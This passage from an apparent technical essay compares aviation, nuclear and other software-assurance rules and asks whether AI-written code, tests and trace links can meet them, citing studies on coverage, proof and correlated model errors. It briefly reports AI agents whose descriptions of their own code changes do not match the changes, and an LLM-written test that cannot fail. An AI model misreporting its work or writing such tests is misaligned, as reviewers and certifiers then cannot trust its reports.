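In the gear warning, `altitude_ft` comes from a separate navigation component. A tester who sets the value by hand can achieve full MC/DC on line 2 without running that component. If the component supplied the altitude in metres, the horn would start sounding at about 3,280 ft. Similarly, a scheduler might start the gear warning only during certain phases of flight, and a tester who starts it by hand would not find out whether the scheduler chose the right phases.

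This objective concerns how thoroughly the requirements-based tests exercised the connections. Pothon explains that developers often misread it as a check of the connections themselves. Reviewers do that check separately, when they examine the design and compare the code with it.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

The HETE-2 study is one of the few to follow roughly the order DO-178C requires. After testing the satellite's software against its specification, Dupuy and Leveson wrote additional tests to reach MC/DC. Most of these showed that the software was correct, but some revealed important errors. One error crashed the program when a faulty magnetometer reading made it use a memory address it had never set. They found another problem, which would not have caused any damage, only because MC/DC required them to test the second condition in an expression.

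Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Only 11% of the program's decisions combined several conditions, so MC/DC was not much harder to reach than decision coverage. The study examined one program and did not test whether spending the same time on more specification-based tests would have found as many errors.

Results are much less consistent when a tool generates tests just to reach coverage. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared tests that a tool generated to satisfy MC/DC with random tests of the same total length. They used seven systems, including four from Rockwell Collins. They made 250 copies of each system, each with one deliberate error, and discarded some copies whose error had no effect. The table gives the median share of faults found when the tests checked only the system's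 outputs, as most real tests do.

| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Space shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, main control | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

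Random tests did better than the generated tests on all four avionics systems. The generated tests were usually short and changed a few inputs while leaving the others at zero or false. They often triggered a fault whose effect never reached an output. When the researchers also checked the internal variables, the generated tests for the first display system found 88.6% of the faults instead of 18.6%. In the three systems outside this group, much of the behaviour starts only after a specific combination of events, which random tests rarely produce.

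Gay and colleagues also tried the tests on ten real faults in early versions of the infusion pump software. Most were omissions, such as missing code for handling simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. A tool that generates tests from the code has nothing to cover where code is missing. For the pump's main control, a median of 1.8% of the generated tests failed, revealing a fault, compared with 27.3% of the random tests.

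Coverage was more useful for choosing among tests that already existed. On the avionics systems, the researchers took a large pool of random tests and kept only those that added MC/DC coverage. These sets generally found slightly more faults than random sets of the same size, for example 81.9% against 76.6% for vertical flight guidance. The researchers also tried a stricter measure, which requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. Tests generated for this measure found 90.5% of the faults in the first display system, but they are harder and more expensive to produce.

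Studies of ordinary software also support using coverage to guide testing. Hutchins, Foster and colleagues at Siemens made 130 faulty versions of seven programs, and test sets with more than 90% coverage usually found significantly more faults than random sets of the same size.

Later studies seemed to conflict. In 2014, Gopinath and colleagues found a strong correlation between statement coverage and fault detection across 250 Java projects. The same year, Inozemtseva and Holmes reported that the correlation within five Java programs was moderate at best when they compared only test sets of equal size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, argue that fixing the size can hide a real relationship. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect a fault, so a random tenth of the tests would detect it about 91%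 of the time. When nearly every set detects the fault, there is little variation for coverage to explain.

Chen and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 231 real faults in Java programs. Test sets built by adding tests that increased coverage detected more faults than random sets of the same size. But when they cut down a set that had detected a fault, keeping just enough tests for full coverage, the smaller set was much less likely to detect it. This is a reason for caution about methods such as *EQ-Robin* (2025), which generates the smallest possible test sets that satisfy MC/DC.

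Defenders of the aviation rules reply that poor results from tests generated for coverage don't count against DO-178C, because the standard doesn't allow developers to use coverage this way. Gay and colleagues agree that coverage works best as a check on tests written for other reasons, but they say the standard doesn't require testers to work in this order and that doing so depends on their honesty. Pothon's account of DO-178C contradicts them about what the standard requires, but honesty is still a problem. A tester can generate a test from the code, link it to a plausible requirement afterwards and produce the same trace table as a colleague who started from the requirement.

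## How nuclear rules trace software, and how other industries compare

Software with complete trace links and full coverage can still do the wrong thing for inputs that nobody tested. At Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in Britain, analysts therefore mathematically compared the reactor protection software with its specification before regulators let the reactors run at full power.

### Category A functions and IEC 60880

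The nuclear industry sorts safety functions into three categories. Functions that play the main part in preventing a serious accident, such as tripping a reactor, belong to Category A, the highest. In a typical trip, a computer finds that a measurement such as coolant pressure has left its safe range and cuts the power to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

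IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, and a companion standard, IEC 62138, covers categories B and C. According to *BS IEC 60880*, BSI's British edition, a system built for category A functions may also perform less important ones. The most important function the system performs then determines its requirements.

The standard works stage by stage:

| Stage | What developers must do | Example: a trip on low coolant pressure |
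|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive the software's functions, timing and response to failures from the system requirements | Specify the pressure limit, the time allowed and what happens if the sensor fails |
| Design | Work from the top down, with separate modules and predictable timing | Read the pressure, compare it and set the output in a fixed loop |
| Code | Follow rules that keep the code simple and easy to check | Avoid interrupts that could delay the loop |
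| Verification | Have a team under separate management check each stage against the one before | Compare the design with the requirement, then the code with the design |
| Modification | Record the reason, analyse the effects and repeat the affected checks | Find every document and test that depends on the old limit |
| Pre-developed software | Show that it suits the job and was well made, using experience from service where it is relevant | Justify a communications library bought from a supplier |

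At each stage, verifiers have to trace each part of the new document to the item it comes from in the earlier one. IEC (2006) lists "verification of each phase" and "auditable documents" among the principles behind the standard. Requiring separate management for verification goes further than DO-178C, which generally requires only that a different person do it.

The current text dates from 2006. The final draft of a replacement, written jointly with the American engineering society IEEE, reached the formal approval stage in January 2026. According to IEC (2026), the revision reflects advances in software engineering since 2006. It will also count as an acceptable set of requirements for software in Class 1E systems, the American term for a plant's electrical safety systems.

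### The American rules and the regulators' common position

In the United States, IEEE 7-4.3.2 sets criteria for computers in nuclear safety systems, and IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its regulatory guides which editions of these standards it accepts and with what exceptions. IEEE 1012 has four levels of rigour, and the NRC expects software in safety systems to meet the highest.

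Under IEEE 1012, verifiers trace each stage's output to the previous stage and back, and check whether the links are correct, consistent and complete. At the highest level, they must also be independent of the developers in their technical work, management and budget. The NRC's standard review plan, its manual for staff, includes traceability among the qualities reviewers look for in a developer's documents. Reviewers can follow a single requirement through the design, code and tests, which the NRC calls a thread audit.

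Regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America have also agreed on a common position. The latest revision of *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, has separate chapters on requirements, design, implementation, verification and change control. All members support the clauses that use "shall", and most support those that use "should". The document is not a standard or a regulation. The members say it still applies to AI.

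The task force wants evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. At the start of a project, the regulator and the plant's operator must agree on what evidence the operator will produce and when. The NRC has taken part in meetings but is not a member, and it reprinted the 2022 revision with two appendices of its own.

### Darlington

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These shutdown systems were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software.

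For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed both sides of the dispute that followed. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to computers. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan, and the board was concerned that the developers had begun coding before issuing the specification. By 1987 the board could not tell whether the software met its requirements.

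The regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who concluded that the documentation was too poor for anyone to review the code properly. He recommended restructuring the program. The station's owner, Ontario Hydro, and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), refused, arguing that the code had performed well in tests and that rewriting it could introduce new errors. When Ontario Hydro assessed the software against IEC 880, the predecessor of IEC 60880, it found many things to improve. In 1989 the two sides agreed on another of Parnas's proposals, an inspection to show that the code was consistent with its specification and did nothing beyond it.

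*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the method. One team rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. A second team worked backwards from the code, producing a table for each part that showed its outputs for all possible inputs. A third team compared the two sets of tables. The analysts then reviewed the results with the regulator in meetings run by an independent consultant.

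For the landing gear warning with the forgotten bench-mode line, the comparison would look like this:

| Situation | Required | Produced by the code |
|---|---|---|
| At or above 1,000 ft | Horn off | Horn off |
| Below 1,000 ft, gear locked, reading no more than 200 ms old | Horn off | Horn off |
| Below 1,000 ft, gear not locked or reading more than 200 ms old | Horn on | Horn on, unless `bench_mode` is true |

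The last row exposes the extra line even if a programmer has linked it to a plausible requirement. The same method would reveal the exclusive OR and the mistyped altitude limit that tests with full MC/DC could miss. It would not reveal that 1,000 ft above sea level is the wrong limit for Denver, because the code and the requirement would match.

The teams did almost all of this by hand and drew their tables in Microsoft Excel. The work took about 35 person-years and filled 25 three-inch binders for each shutdown system. Reports usually put the code at about 26,000 lines, which works out to three or four lines per person per working day. Both figures depend on what counts as a line. When Craigen and colleagues asked for a clearer count of the first system, they were given 2,547 executable lines and 19,586 lines of comments.

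The inspection found discrepancies, and the developers changed the code where these raised a safety concern. According to Parnas, one was a major error that ambiguous documentation had caused and earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that the software was already good enough and that they had needed the mathematics only to get a licence. A separate analysis, suggested by their consultant Nancy Leveson, worked backwards from possible hazards to the code. It found no error that could cause a hazard but led to 42 changes.

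Kelly, who did some of the checking, writes in *Parnas Tables* that the exercise cost upwards of $30 million "with no increase in safety". His claim about safety is hard to reconcile with the changes Craigen and colleagues report. His complaint that the process ignored the compiler and the program's timing is stronger, because an error in either could prevent the reactor's computers from doing what the tables specified.

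The accounts also disagree about the cost. Craigen and colleagues put the two computer systems at about C$16 million, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly gives more than $18 million for the verification alone, but he got this from a rough multiplication that seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The delay probably cost more than the checking on either figure. It lasted at least two to three months, and each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest. (Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also held up the station.)

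The regulator allowed operation at 1% power in November 1989, after the inspection of the first system, and at full power in February 1990. In its letter, the regulator called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence allowed no changes to the existing software, because the regulator could not have judged whether a change was safe without repeating the whole comparison.

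For the new version, the developers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start. This split the comparison into two smaller steps, from requirements to design and from design to code. Lawford and Wassyng describe tools that turned the first step into theorems for a computer program to prove. The developers also listed likely changes in advance and kept the code affected by each one in its own module. They checked many constants over a range of values, so a later engineer could change one within its range without a new proof.

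This time the regulator followed one slice of the finished software in detail instead of reviewing all of it. Wassyng and colleagues consider this sufficient once the regulator is satisfied with the people and the process, because developers cannot know in advance which slice it will choose. A rare error elsewhere in the program could still go undetected.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the east coast of England, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system without computers. Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, describes the primary system as designed to protect against all faults. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, would not consent to its use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that the system was safe enough. According to a minister's statement in Hansard's *Sizewell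 B*, the inspectorate also published its requirements for the software.

The reactor's American supplier, Westinghouse, wrote the software. As at Darlington, the analysis came after the code was written. Analysts in Britain studied it with MALPAS, a static analysis tool, which examines a program without running it. MALPAS works out mathematically how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, and analysts can compare the result with a specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the work.

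Nuclear Electric also dealt with the problem that Kelly would later raise about Darlington, which is that the compiler and other tools can introduce errors when they turn correct source code into the binary code stored in the computer's memory chips. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) describes a largely automated way to show that the source code and binary code are equivalent. In aviation, checking a representative sample of code sequences may be enough, even at level A.

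Sizewell's protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, nearly four times the count usually given for Darlington. In an open letter, the British Computer Society's group on safety-critical software pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification. Brian Wichmann, the group's acting chairman, told The Independent that Nuclear Electric had done a good job but questioned whether anyone could rely on so much code. A manager at the plant replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

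The inspectorate agreed with the operator about the letter. According to Hansard (1993), it saw no safety issue in the letter that it was not already dealing with. The reactor started up in 1995 with the computer-based system in place.

British regulators have kept to this approach. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, reviewed a later reactor design, it looked for evidence of good development and for independent checks, including static analysis, statistical testing and compiler validation. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to assess the protection software for Hinkley Point C, again with MALPAS. Atkins expected the work to be the largest formal proof yet done with the tool, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

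Inspectors also check traceability in smaller systems. For ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 54097* (2025), they visited the contractor modifying the software of a large crane above the reactor. Builders were already using the crane, but it would need to meet further safety requirements before handling loads for the operating plant. The inspectors checked whether the contractor could trace the software changes to those requirements, and gave a green rating in all three areas they examined.

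### Stricter about the system, looser about the method

Shutting down a reactor usually makes it safe, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot simply switch off its controls. Nuclear designers can therefore build a small protection system with one main job and keep it separate from the computers that run the plant. Darlington's first shutdown system had no operating system and repeated its calculations about every 50 milliseconds. Wassyng and colleagues consider it essential to separate safety from control, because a combined system would be too complex for anyone to guarantee. DO-178C sets no comparable limit on what a program may do.

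Nuclear rules also put more weight on diversity, meaning that different equipment does the same safety job in different ways. Darlington's two shutdown systems had separate sensors, computers from different makers and different programming languages. Each system also had to be able to detect every accident on the design list through two different kinds of measurement. Diversity is part of defence in depth, in which several layers have to fail before anyone is harmed. Aircraft makers often use dissimilar computers to meet the rule against single failures, but DO-178C does not require them to write a second program.

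Diversity also makes the reliability target for each system easier to test. Each Darlington shutdown system was allowed to be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. Suppose a protection system fails once in every 1,000 demands. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1% after about 4,600 tests. Passing 4,600 tests without a failure would therefore give about 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, if the tests resemble real demands and the testers recognise every wrong output. Testing of this kind is impractical for Butler and Finelli's aviation target.

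Two such systems would fail together only once in a million demands if their failures were independent. That is a big assumption for software, because two teams working from the same wrong requirement may make the same mistake. This problem is called common-cause failure, and IEC 60880 has a clause on it.

A nuclear plant's safety case is also reviewed regularly, whereas DO-178C sets no timetable for such reviews. According to ONR (2025), international standards recommend a full safety review about every ten years, and the third one at Sizewell B concluded that the plant could safely operate until at least 2035.

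Aviation rules are more prescriptive than nuclear rules about how developers show that software is correct. A company that follows DO-178C knows from its software's level how many objectives it must meet and which coverage measure applies. IEC 60880 has no comparable levels and does not require MC/DC, and British regulators leave it largely to the operator to argue that its evidence is sufficient. This flexibility let regulators ask for the comparisons at Darlington and Sizewell B, but it also made the process unpredictable for developers. Ontario Hydro's staff concluded from Darlington that the industry needed an agreed standard and that regulators should not change the rules partway through a project.

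### Rail, cars and medical devices

The main standards in other industries also require tracing, but they differ in where the record starts and how far down it goes:

| Industry and standard | Scale, least to most strict | What developers must trace | Depth | Structural coverage at the strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DO-178C | E to A | Requirements to code and tests, in both directions | Source code at levels C to A, and object code at A | MC/DC |
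| Nuclear: IEC 60880 | Category A functions only | Each stage to the one before | Source code | No single measure imposed |
| Rail: EN 50716, successor to EN 50128 | Basic integrity, then 1 to 4 | Requirements to design, code and tests | Software components | Usually branch coverage (each branch taken both ways) with a second measure |
| Cars: ISO 26262 | A to D | Safety requirements to their source, the design and tests | Software units, the smallest parts tested separately | MC/DC highly recommended |
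| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | A to C | System requirements, software requirements, tests and measures that control risks | The part of the software that could contribute to a hazard | None specified |

Level A is the strictest level in aviation but the least strict for cars and medical devices. When the car standard lists a method as "highly recommended", a developer can still use another method with a good justification. The car standard also focuses on safety requirements, so a function that doesn't affect safety may need no trace links.

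The medical standard links tracing to harm most directly. For software that could contribute to an injury, developers record a chain from the hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, the specific cause, the measure that controls the risk and the test of that measure. If a wrong unit conversion could cause an infusion pump to deliver an overdose, an engineer who later changes the conversion can follow the record directly to that hazard. An engineer using DO-178C's trace data could follow it only to the system requirement and would need the separate safety assessment to find the hazard.

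## The view that AI-written code fits the existing rules

People who think AI-written code fits the existing rules point out that DO-178C, IEC 60880 and the standards for trains, cars and medical devices all set conditions for requirements, code and tests. A reviewer can compare line 2 of the gear warning with L1 without knowing who or what wrote it, and T1 to T5 will pass or fail the same way. If AI-written code arrives with reviewed requirements, trace links, tests drawn from the requirements and full coverage, it has the same evidence behind it as any other code, and a human author would not make up for any evidence that was missing.

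Developers already rely on compilers in this way. A compiler produces nearly every instruction that runs on the aircraft, yet projects typically do not seek approval for it. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, says this is acceptable because tests of the software verify the compiler's output. On this view, a language model, the kind of AI that writes text and code, is another unapproved tool whose output people check. The comparison overstates the similarity, since a compiler starts from code with an exact meaning, while a language model usually starts from English.

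EASA took much the same position in its September 2026 paper. It accepts that full and independent verification of an AI tool's output may make qualification unnecessary, but says that an organisation relying on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA offered this position as a contribution to international discussion. It changes little, because the existing standards already require no qualification for a tool that writes requirements or source code if people verify the result independently of the tool.

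### When a tool needs qualification

DO-330, which RTCA issued alongside DO-178C in 2011, sets out how to qualify a tool. Qualification becomes necessary when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies what the tool produced. The rigour depends partly on what a faulty tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, lists three criteria:

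- **Criterion 1.** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that turns engineers' diagrams into source code is the usual example.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and developers also use its results to justify skipping other work. An example would be a proof tool whose results allow them to cut back on testing.
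- **Criterion 3.** The tool could miss an error, but developers claim credit only for the check it performs. A program that compares source code with a coding standard belongs here.

The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), as EASA sets out in its guidance on DO-178C:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
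| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives, five more than DO-178C sets for level A software itself. TQL-5 has 14 and treats the tool as a black box, so the tool's makers don't have to reveal how they developed it. Most tools that need qualification fall under TQL-5. Each qualification holds only for a specific system, although developers can reuse much of the evidence on the next project.

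### Why a code generator can qualify and a language model cannot

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains what developers gain from a qualified code generator. Suppose an engineer draws L1 as a diagram, with one block that compares the altitude with 1,000 and another that combines the two gear conditions with "or". The generator has a rule for each kind of block, and the rule for "or" might be to write `||`. Its makers write all the rules as requirements for the tool. Reviewers check that each rule is correct, and testers check that the generator follows it.

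Developers can then skip most source code reviews, including the checks that the code complies with the low-level requirements, traces to them and follows the coding standard. They still have to analyse running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. Under one arrangement, testing the generator on representative diagrams during qualification also replaces the tests against low-level requirements that developers would otherwise repeat for each version of the software. Somebody must still review the diagram, because the generator will copy any error in it, such as a wrong altitude limit, into the code.

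A large language model (LLM) has no such list of rules. It accepts any request in English, its responses depend on billions of fitted parameters, and it may write different code when given the same request twice. Reviewers therefore cannot check it rule by rule, and good results on a sample of requests are weak evidence of how it will handle the next one. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". He works for Astra Labs, which sells AI tools for this kind of work, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He recommends that projects label everything an AI generates and record whether someone has reviewed it.

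TQL-5 requires no evidence about how a tool's makers developed it, so a company could propose a language model as a criterion 3 tool that, for example, looks for missing trace links. The company would have to show that the model meets the requirements set for that job. According to Pothon, the committee wanted assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. Current experiments with trace links do not come close to showing this.

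### Checking AI-written code with a proof

Developers can also pair an unqualified tool with a qualified one that checks its output. Pothon lists the conditions that DO-330's supporting material sets for this. The checking tool must cover every objective that applies to the output, the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with it, and no single error may affect both tools. Separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches can help meet the last condition.

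Formal proof is a natural choice for the second tool. A person approves a contract, which is an exact statement of what a piece of code must do for every permitted input. The AI writes the code, and a program called a prover tries to show mathematically that the code satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the AI tries again. A contract for the gear warning could read:

*After the code runs, `horn` is ON if and only if `altitude_ft` < 1000 and either `gear_locked` is false or `reading_age_ms` > 200.*

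A prover would reject the forgotten bench-mode line, the exclusive OR and the mistyped limit. The Darlington tables would also expose these errors, but would require years of work by hand. Aviation regulators would not need a new rule to accept a prover's proofs, because EASA already recognises DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. The prover would normally need to be qualified.

*AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) describes GNAT Foundry, a product from AdaCore, which makes programming tools for avionics. GNAT Foundry combines AI code generation with requirements tracing and with proof in SPARK, a language based on Ada. AdaCore advertises that the product "proves every line", but this is the vendor's own claim.

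*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) provides independent evidence from other languages. It measured how often language models could write code that was proved to meet a given specification. The success rate was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, three languages designed for or widely used in formal proof. On a harder set of Lean tasks, all the models combined solved 7.6%. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 performed best, though newer models have since overtaken them. A failure in these tests is also less serious than a failure in flight, because the prover rejects the code and the developer loses only time.

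Few companies build industrial software in these languages, so Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, let the AI write ordinary Java. Their system, FORGE, translates the Java into formal models, checks them and sends any problems back to the AI. Wei and Zhu describe the resulting evidence as a step toward certification, and see it as an advantage that the developer never has to read the formal models. This could be a drawback for certification, since somebody has to confirm that the properties FORGE proves are the ones the requirements call for.

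### Experiments with requirements, tests and trace links

Aircraft makers have begun to try language models on the requirements that come before code. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses Boeing AI to extract information from project documents. It generates high-level requirements in text, low-level requirements as graphical models, and tests from both. The team judges the tests by inserting single faults into sample models and checking whether the tests detect them. This measures how well the tests detect departures from the model, but if the AI misinterpreted the original document, the tests could detect every inserted fault and still check for the wrong behaviour.

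There is much more research on tests for ordinary software. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five language models to write short Python programs and kept one faulty program per task, choosing faults that were hard to detect. They then had the models write tests, either by continuing the session in which the faulty code had appeared or in a new session with only the task description. Tests from the new sessions detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests from the continued sessions.

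Line coverage did not reveal this difference, averaging between 95% and 99% for every model under both arrangements. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests did not eliminate the difference. Providing the task description along with the code barely helped, which suggests that a model relies mainly on the code once it has seen it. Detection rates were low partly because the study used difficult faults and mostly small models, so the comparison between the two arrangements is more informative than either rate.

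Other experiments found the same pattern:

- In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests from faulty code. On average, only about 3% of these tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one.
- *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supplied both a description of the correct behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. The models' tests still caught at most about 30% of them.
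- *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on faulty code does not reliably indicate whether a model's tests will detect the fault.

Seres gives an extreme example, in which a language model had to test a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test got its expected answer by calling the same function, so it could never fail. DO-178C's rule that testers must work from the requirements would exclude such a test, and the experiments suggest that this rule matters at least as much when the tester is an AI.

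For trace links, researchers usually give a model a set of requirements and finished code, and ask it to work out which belong together. Recall is the share of true links it finds, and precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, used GPT-5 on three collections of Java software: a tourist guide (eTour), a health records system (iTrust) and a drone system (Dronology). The averages were:

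| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist 20 files with similar wording, then judge each one | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Read all the code and report links | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Read all the code and prefer false links to missed ones | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Have two copies of the model argue and a third decide | 24.5% | 71.0% |

The shortlist missed many links because code often uses different words from the requirement. The debate method gave the best balance under a score that favours recall, but it did worst on the drone system, the closest of the three to certified software. It found 198 of the 393 true links and suggested 554 false ones. An engineer would have to check all 752 suggestions and would still be missing about half the true links. *TraceLLM* (2026), which used different prompting methods, reached about 60–70% recall and concluded that this was too low to remove human oversight.

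Recovering links from finished code is harder than recording them during development, which is what DO-178C calls for. An AI that writes line 2 from L1 could record the link immediately. But the record would be the AI's own account of its work, and Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI agents' descriptions of their code changes do not always match the changes.

### One misunderstanding can pass every check

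Suppose a language model writes H1 from S1 but measures the 1,000 ft from sea level, so the horn cannot sound on an approach to Denver. If it then repeats the error in L1, the code and the tests, the trace links, test results and coverage will all look right. A human team could make the same mistake, but the people who write the requirement, the code and the tests each have a chance to notice it.

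A company could give each job to a different model, which would help if different models made different mistakes. Engineers once had a similar hope for human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The full benefit, as with Darlington's two shutdown systems, depends on failures being independent.

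*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they used a specification that had been corrected after an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran a million more.

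Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

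In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the same specification to 23 models in five coding systems and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests, a higher share than among the students' programs. This is good evidence that AI can write code of this kind, although the problem is decades old and the models may have seen material about it in training.

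The failures were again correlated. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code from different companies' models.

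Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and almost any two partners would outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The remaining groups failed about 416 times each on average, close to the maximum of 419, as expected if two of the three programs shared a mistake.

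Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, where a safety-critical program most needs an independent check.

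It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But in tests of general knowledge and reasoning, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither settles the question for avionics.

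Studies outside programming also found strong correlations between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored lower than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If reviewing code is at all similar, replacing a second human reviewer with a second model would lose much of the benefit of independence.

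### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people could write and approve the requirements and leave the rest to the AI. An engineer who knows about airports could specify height above the ground in H1, which would leave the AI no choice to make, but the AI could still misread H1 when it writes L1 or the code. People wrote the launch interceptor specification and had already corrected it once, but many of the AI programs got the circle wrong. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to a remaining ambiguity about angles.

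An AI makes design decisions as it writes code. If it picks a 200-millisecond limit on sensor readings, it has in effect created a derived requirement. Unless somebody notices the requirement and writes it down, the safety assessors won't know about it. People can prevent this by writing the low-level requirements themselves, but then they have done most of the design and the AI saves them only the coding.

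Another reply is to separate verification from development. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support this, because tests improved when the model worked from the task description alone. Yet those tests still missed about three quarters of the faults, and a new session with the same model is prone to the same mistakes. Using another company's model may help somewhat, but EASA's paper does not specify whether a second model would make verification independent. On the evidence so far, a regulator would have good reason not to accept it as independent, because models from different companies have failed on the same inputs. Human reviewers are the safer choice, provided there are enough of them to read what the AI writes.

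Proof offers the best protection against errors in the code itself. A prover works by logic and does not share a language model's error patterns, so it would reject the wrong circle if the contract defined the right one. But it checks only what the contract covers. If a contract specified when the horn must sound but not when it must stay silent, code that never stopped the horn would pass. The gear warning contract above also does not cover how quickly the horn must sound or whether the compiler translated the code correctly, so developers would need other evidence for both. And if a language model writes both the contract and the code, it can put the wrong altitude in both, and the proof will succeed.

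## Why tracing and coverage fail on a trained neural network

If AI-written code measures altitude from the wrong place, a reviewer can find the line that does it, but a trained neural network has no such line. Its behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs matched a set of examples. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this affects the checks in DO-178C.

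### A gear warning made of nine numbers

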